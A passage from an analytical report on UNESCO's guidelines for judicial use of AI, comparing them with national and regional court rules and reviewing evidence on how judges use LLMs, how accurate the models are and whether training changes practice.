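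Judges with the specific training sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had only the general course. In a district where about a fifth of judges were trained, the median share, courts resolved 6.3% more cases, or 1,848 more a year. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. The researchers also had an LLM compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the course. It chose the later ruling 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and specific training, compared with 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample of the pairs agreed with the LLM about 71% of the time, which is close to how often they agreed with each other.

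The chat logs are more worrying, because in about a fifth of prompts judges handed over substantive work, for example by asking the AI to assess the right decision or to write the reasoning without much input. The UNESCO draft would allow this if the judge also did an independent analysis, but a chat log can't show whether that happened. The appeal figures are only a partial check, because they cover a single year and do not yet include reversals by higher courts. Nearly 60% of all prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept, and in about another fifth the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up.

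The guidelines address steering through disclosure and the right to contest. If the landlord in the invented example learns that the judge consulted a chatbot before reading the file, he can ask what she typed and what it answered, and argue that she repeated its mistake. This should work fairly well for errors of law, which an appeal court can examine afresh. It works less well for matters of degree, such as whether a witness was credible or whether a sentence should be 18 months or 24, because appeal courts usually give the trial judge some leeway there and the judge may not realise that the AI's suggestion had any effect. The draft doesn't require judges to write down a provisional view before consulting the AI or to save the whole exchange, though both would help.

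People may also see no reason to contest a decision made with AI. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate.

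### Are LLMs unfit for legal analysis?

The draft bases some of its limits on how LLMs work. According to Gutiérrez, LLMs stitch together pieces of language by probability, "without any reference to meaning", and so cannot substitute for legal reasoning. Marval reports a similar premise in the final guidelines. The quotation comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, published before ChatGPT was released.

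This is a weak argument for a rule about courts. A court mainly needs to know how good a system's legal analysis is, and researchers can measure that without settling whether a system that predicts words grasps their meaning.

The evidence available when Gutiérrez wrote supported him. One study he cites, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law*, found that leading models gave false answers to specific legal queries 69% to 88% of the time. Later results are much better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, gave their work more analytical depth. Vincent AI, which draws its answers from legal sources, did not increase the number of hallucinations.

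A second trial, at the University of Minnesota, addressed the worry that AI erodes lawyers' own reasoning. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved the overall performance of about 100 students by nearly 60%. Students who used it early on also did better later, after the researchers had taken it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

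LLMs have also taken the judge's role in experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, which suggests it has some grasp of what legal texts mean. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, though consistent sentences can still be wrong.

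Other tests show why the checking rule is still needed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave wrong answers with high confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that the legislature had since amended. Because the tools differ so much, it is useful for parties to know which one a judge used. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), LLMs took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and often relied on case law that did not fit the facts. The examiners concluded that "judgment remains human", but they knew they were marking AI, which may have affected their view.

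LLMs may also be too easy to persuade. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an experiment that tested whether AI judges favour some advocates regardless of the merits. Four LLMs of varying quality argued both sides of real appeals on which the judges had split, and other LLMs decided who was right. Legal Futures reported the result under the headline *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*. A judge who asks a chatbot to weigh two written arguments might therefore get an answer that favours the better-funded side.

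The draft's blanket advice against using general-purpose LLMs for legal analysis is out of date. Several of these experiments used long-outdated models, so they probably understate what a judge can get from AI today. The advice to check every output still makes sense, because even rare errors matter to the people whose cases contain them.

### Is there a right to a human judge?

Satterthwaite argues that people have a right to a human judge, which she derives from their right to an independent and impartial tribunal. She repeated this in an October 2025 statement, reproduced in Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025). The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights establishes the right to such a tribunal, and the UN committee that interprets the covenant treats that right as absolute. The step from "tribunal" to "human judge" is Satterthwaite's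 own interpretation. It's also unclear what counts as access to a human judge. If software decided small claims and any loser could have a judge rehear the case, that might meet her condition. The UNESCO draft's ban on binding decisions by AI alone would still rule this out if the software was generative AI.

Many arguments for human judges depend on AI making mistakes, such as inventing rulings, missing amendments, reproducing bias or being swayed by a clever advocate. These arguments get weaker as the systems improve. Judges make mistakes too, so for some routine cases the same arguments could eventually support using AI instead.

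Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, accepts that human judges are biased, and her argument rests largely on procedure. She draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people assess a court's fairness by whether they can put their side of the case (voice), whether they believe the authority is trying to be fair (trust), whether they are treated with dignity as full members of society (standing) and whether the treatment is even-handed (neutrality). Voice matters to them even when it is unlikely to change the result. An AI system that made no errors might seem neutral and still leave a defendant feeling that nobody had listened.

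The experiments by Chen and colleagues are a problem for this argument. If a reviewer who barely looks at the case can restore most people's sense of fairness, then public perception justifies only a token human reviewer. Justifying more requires arguing that litigants are owed a real hearing even if they would not notice its absence.

The arguments from responsibility and independence don't depend on whether AI makes mistakes or how people perceive it. Saad points out that an algorithm can't be held morally or legally responsible for a ruling. Satterthwaite warns that governments as well as suppliers could use a system's design to influence judges, which would threaten their independence. This risk applies whether AI advises judges or replaces them, but the draft regulates advice much more lightly.

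## How do the guidelines compare with national and regional rules, and who has used them?

Most judicial rules on AI, like Gutiérrez's consultation draft, allow judges to get help from AI but require them to decide the case themselves. The rules differ on whether judges must tell the parties when they use AI, which tasks are off limits, and what a court must do before it adopts a tool.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises judges and their staff on everyday use. The judiciary first issued it in December 2023 and last updated it in October 2025. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, covers how the judiciary as a whole adopts AI. Canada has guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council, interim principles from the Federal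 Court, and guidance on court operations from the Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* summarises all three. Colombia regulates AI through the Higher Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024). The Council of Europe's CEPEJ guidelines of December 2025 cover only generative AI.

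| Text | Addressed to | Binding? | Must judges disclose AI use? | Barred or discouraged | Before adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO consultation draft | Judicial bodies, judges, court staff | No | Yes | Relying on AI alone for decisions about rights; general chatbots for legal analysis | Impact assessment and consultation |
| England and Wales | Judges, tribunal members and their staff; senior judiciary for adoption | Guidance is not mandatory | Not generally | Letting AI decide; legal research and analysis | Review by a central steering group |
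| Canada | Judges (Council); the court itself (Federal Court); court operations (Commissioner) | Mostly guidance | No case-by-case duty in the Federal Court's promise | Delegating decisions | Public consultation before the Federal Court uses AI in judgments |
| Colombia | All judges and judicial staff | Yes | Yes, including prompts | Assessing evidence, solving legal problems, free chatbots | Impact and privacy analysis |
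| Council of Europe | Justice authorities and legal professionals | No | Yes, for any part of a decision | Assessing evidence; novel or constitutional questions | Risk assessment, then pilots in phases |

Colombia's agreement is the only text in the table that clearly binds judges. Universidad de los Andes' catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence -AI- Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* lists the English guidance as in force but not mandatory. The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026) points out that Colombia's agreement has no sanctions of its own, and an English judge who ignored the guidance and cited an invented case would presumably still face an appeal.

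### Telling the parties

English judges do not generally have to disclose that they used AI, because the guidance treats it as part of the research and preparation behind a judgment. This makes some sense for legal research, since judges don't tell the parties which textbooks they opened, and anyone can look up a real precedent that a chatbot found. The argument is weaker when AI has summarised the evidence or suggested how to weigh it, because the judgment may not show this and the parties then have nothing to contest. New Zealand takes the same position as England. In California, however, judges should consider disclosure if AI helped create content for the public, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*.

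The Commission lists Canada among the jurisdictions that require disclosure, but bases this on the Federal Court's promise not to use AI in its judgments and orders "without first engaging in public consultation". Litigants could learn from a consultation that the court plans to use AI, but not whether a judge had used it in their case. The Federal Court does require litigants to disclose AI-generated content in their filings.

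Colombia requires the most detail. When generative AI affects a substantive decision, the judge must record the tool, model and provider, the date, the purpose and the prompts, and confirm having read and accepted the terms of use. The judge must also mark the generated text, for example with quotation marks or italics. The prompts are the most useful part of the record because they show whether the judge asked for better wording or asked who should win. Requiring this much detail may also discourage judges from disclosing that they used AI. *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025), a study of Colombian judicial staff, reports continuing doubts about which uses staff must declare, when and where.

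CEPEJ gives the parties a right to know which elements of a ruling AI assisted, but does not ask for the prompts.

### What is off limits

The English guidance advises judges against using AI for legal research that they can't verify independently. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason is now outdated, as is the similar one in UNESCO's draft. However, the guidance sets a useful minimum that the draft lacks by requiring judges to always read the underlying documents, even when they have an AI summary.

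The 2026 position statement is firmer. According to the Scottish Legal News article *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. The 2025 guidance still includes tips for using public chatbots, such as disabling the chat history, so the statement seems to have made part of it out of date.

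CEPEJ is more specific about types of case. It says courts should not entrust AI with cases that need a novel interpretation of the law, or use generative AI to interpret recent regulations that it may not have learned. Cases that involve children, fundamental rights or detention need full human intervention, with AI limited to technical support. CEPEJ also excludes AI from ruling on whether a law is constitutional. It argues that AI is not capable of this, and that the exclusion should stand even if AI becomes capable, because such rulings affect how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. The second argument is better because progress in AI does not weaken it.

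CEPEJ also deals more directly with pressure on judges. It says that judges may opt out of receiving AI suggestions and never have to justify departing from one, and that developers should not design the models to be as persuasive as possible. But it recommends elsewhere that judges should not have to activate the system themselves and that procedural law should determine its use in advance, which fits poorly with the right to opt out.

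New South Wales has a stricter rule than UNESCO. Its chief justice has barred judges from using generative AI to formulate reasons or analyse evidence, and even to edit or proofread a judgment. UNESCO's draft allows a judge to correct grammar with AI if she checks the result. The New South Wales ban is easier to follow and reduces the risk that AI will influence a judgment unnoticed, but it also rules out proofreading, which is one of the safest uses.

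### What a court has to do first

In England, a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before new products or uses can go ahead. This resembles the impact assessment in UNESCO's draft, and having a judge in charge helps protect independence. UNESCO's assessment would also include public consultation, which Scottish Legal News does not mention among the English safeguards.

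CEPEJ wants courts to identify a problem and consider conventional software before they turn to generative AI. They should then introduce it in phases:

- Before any use, the court trains its staff and sets up an oversight committee.
- At first, AI does administrative work, such as extracting names and dates from files.
- Next, it drafts routine orders and checks whether appeals meet formal requirements.
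- Last, it helps with case-law research and, in highly standardised procedures, proposes drafts of decisions.

The last phase requires positive evaluations of the earlier ones and a plan for reversing course. CEPEJ suggests piloting the phases on payment orders, small claims and other cases decided mainly on documents. CEPEJ's phased approach is more practical than UNESCO's draft, which lists duties but gives courts little guidance on the order in which to take on tasks. Many courts have already started using AI without following this approach. In an October 2025 survey that drew replies from 33 of 43 member states, 46% reported generative AI in their courts, and about three quarters of those had standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT.

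Courts in the European Union also face binding law. The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. High-risk systems are legal but carry obligations such as risk management and human oversight. Because the classification depends on intended use, a research tool sold to courts plainly qualifies, but a general chatbot that a judge opens on her own initiative arguably does not, so non-binding guidance remains important for individual use. The obligations were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

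### Colombia: from a ChatGPT ruling to binding rules

In January 2023 a labour judge in Cartagena used ChatGPT to "extend the arguments" of a ruling on healthcare for a child with autism. The judge disclosed this in the ruling. Some of the chatbot's legal references were imprecise.

The Constitutional Court first addressed judicial use of AI in ruling T-323 of August 2024. It held that drafting a decision with AI does not in itself violate due process, as long as the tool does not replace the judge's decision-making. The judge in the case had reached his decision first and used ChatGPT only to support the reasoning, but the court found that he should have been more transparent about how he used it. The court also set out twelve criteria for all judges, including transparency, privacy, verification and the "non-substitution of human rationality", and called on the Higher Council of the Judiciary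 to write guidelines.

In July 2024 the Council surveyed judicial staff and found that about 30% had used AI at work and 92% thought guidelines were necessary. It formalised an alliance with UNESCO on 10 October and issued its agreement on the use of AI on 16 December, a year before UNESCO published the final guidelines. The agreement applies to about 38,000 people in 6,500 courts and divides their uses of AI into levels.

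| Level | Examples | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Emails, translation, minutes, presentations | General duties only |
| Detailed review | Finding case law, transcribing hearings, drafting procedural orders, suggesting arguments | Check the output in detail |
| Special care | Simulating decisions, summarising testimony, helping with reasoning, helping to decide standardised, recurring cases | Extra attention to transparency, accountability and privacy |
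| Any other use of generative AI | Whatever the agreement does not list | Only with a tool that the Council provides or authorises |

This is more useful to a judge than a list of principles because she can look up the task. It also distinguishes levels of risk more finely than the English guidance, which lists summarising as a potentially useful task without separating a summary of an email from a summary of testimony.

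But the top level is hard to reconcile with the list of duties. Judges must not use AI to assess evidence, scrutinise facts or solve legal problems, yet they may use it to simulate decisions in a specific case and to help decide recurring ones. Presumably the Council means that AI may inform these steps but not perform them. UNESCO's draft leaves the same distinction unclear.

For the two higher levels, staff must also avoid tools that do not let them know where the training data came from and how the tool works. This duty may be impossible to meet, because the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their full training data. Read literally, it would exclude Copilot, which the judiciary licenses for all its staff. The agreement is less strict about the judiciary's own projects, for which its technical unit must consider tools that have been through an impact analysis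 and give priority to suppliers that permit audits.

The rules have not stopped serious errors. In November 2025 the Supreme Court set aside a ruling by a tribunal in Sincelejo that attributed nonexistent passages to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court cited T-323 and warned judges to verify their sources, though the Blavatnik School of Government's account does not establish that the tribunal had used AI. In December a Bogotá tribunal annulled a criminal conviction because the judge, in a text produced with automated or AI-assisted drafting, had relied on judgments that did not exist. It also referred the matter for discipline. These cases suggest that the ordinary duty to give reasons provides much of the enforcement missing from the agreement.

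### Did UNESCO shape the Colombian rules?

UNESCO's influence is unusually well documented here, because the Council acknowledges it in the agreement's preamble. The Council says the alliance brought it UNESCO's "permanent contribution and feedback" and let it add UNESCO's principles and guidelines to the sources it was analysing. UNESCO probably supplemented a text that was already under way, since the alliance began only two months before the agreement and the Council had been holding workshops before the alliance.

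The principles also suggest that the Constitutional Court supplied most of the agreement's framework and UNESCO some of the additions. Eleven of the agreement's fifteen principles correspond to the court's twelve criteria, some almost word for word. The other four are the primacy of fundamental rights, multi-stakeholder governance, information security and explainability, and each has a counterpart in UNESCO's consultation draft.

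Colombia also influenced UNESCO. Gutiérrez, who wrote UNESCO's first draft, had filed an expert brief with the Constitutional Court in 2023. Felipe Guzmán, a consultant to the Higher Council, was one of the draft's twenty outside experts. With so few people involved on both sides, some of the resemblance would have arisen even without a formal alliance.

The Council based Colombia's rules on a draft of the UNESCO guidelines, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes. UNESCO revised that draft again in May 2025. The Blavatnik School of Government calls Colombia the first country to implement the 2025 guidelines, but they were unfinished when the Council wrote its rules.

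### Does training change what judges do?

UNESCO's draft and the Colombian agreement both rely on training. The main Colombian evidence comes from a 50-hour course that the Universidad de los Andes and the national judicial school ran from February to June 2024, before the agreement existed. Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed 1,391 participants at the start and 824 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
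| At least moderately familiar with AI | 37% | 85% |
| Use generative AI for work | 26% | 44% |
| Use some form of AI for work every day | 5% | 17% |
| See possible negative aspects of generative AI in justice | 77% | 89% |
| Use chatbots to search for case law | 59% | 59% |

The last row is the most troubling because using chatbots to search for case law remained just as common after the course, even though the course stressed that they are unreliable sources of law and participants said they knew about the problem. Most participants also kept using free versions. Gutiérrez and Peralta conclude that a judiciary needs rules and safer tools as well as training.

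The improvements are difficult to interpret. Participants had volunteered for the course, there was no control group, and the researchers could not match each person's answers before and after. About four in ten of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second, and they may have been the less enthusiastic ones. Their absence could explain the whole rise in the share of people using generative AI at work, because the number who reported using it was about 370 before the course (26% of 1,391) and about 360 after (44% of 824). It can't explain the rise in familiarity, from about 520 people to 700, or in daily use of AI, from about 75 to 140. But AI use was spreading quickly in 2024, and some of these people would have taken it up without a course.

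Gutiérrez and Peralta say their design supports only hypotheses about the course's effects. The randomised trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan is much stronger evidence that training increases use. Neither study tested whether UNESCO's guidelines, or any others, make judges more careful.

### Uptake elsewhere

Similar wording is weak evidence that a court copied UNESCO. The English guidance recommends AI for finding material that a judge "would recognise as correct", and UNESCO's draft has nearly the same rule. The English guidance came first and Gutiérrez used it as a source, so UNESCO probably took the idea from it. UNESCO's draft quotes its definition of generative AI from a CEPEJ working group, and Colombia's agreement uses almost the same words while crediting UNESCO, CEPEJ and the OECD together.

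The guidelines are more likely to have influenced Paraguay's 2026 policy on AI in its courts, because UNESCO supported the work, though that support doesn't show which provisions came from the guidelines. Morocco's rules, reported in December 2026, appeared a year after the final guidelines, but timing alone cannot establish a connection.

In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission cites UNESCO's draft at length and expects it to influence practice around the world. It recommends that Victoria's chief justice consider issuing public guidelines for judges that include a ban on AI decision-making. The state's Supreme Court had told the Commission that it had no plans to issue any. So far the draft has only been cited in Victoria, and any guidelines issued there could draw on many other models. South Korean guidelines of February 2025 advise judges not to rely "exclusively" on AI. UNESCO's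 draft uses the same word, but it is an obvious choice and so weak evidence of borrowing.

India's clearest rules come from the High Court of Kerala, and they differ from UNESCO's approach. Kerala forbids the use of AI to reach "any findings, reliefs, order or judgement under any circumstances", whereas UNESCO's draft objects to relying on AI alone. Kerala's courts must also record every use of an AI tool and how a person verified the output. A later reviewer could use that record to check whether human oversight took place, which makes Kerala's rule easier to enforce than UNESCO's. Two Indian specialists, Ameen Jauhar and Krishna Ravi Srinivas, commented on UNESCO's draft, but the Victorian Law Reform Commission's account of the Kerala policy does not trace the policy to the guidelines.
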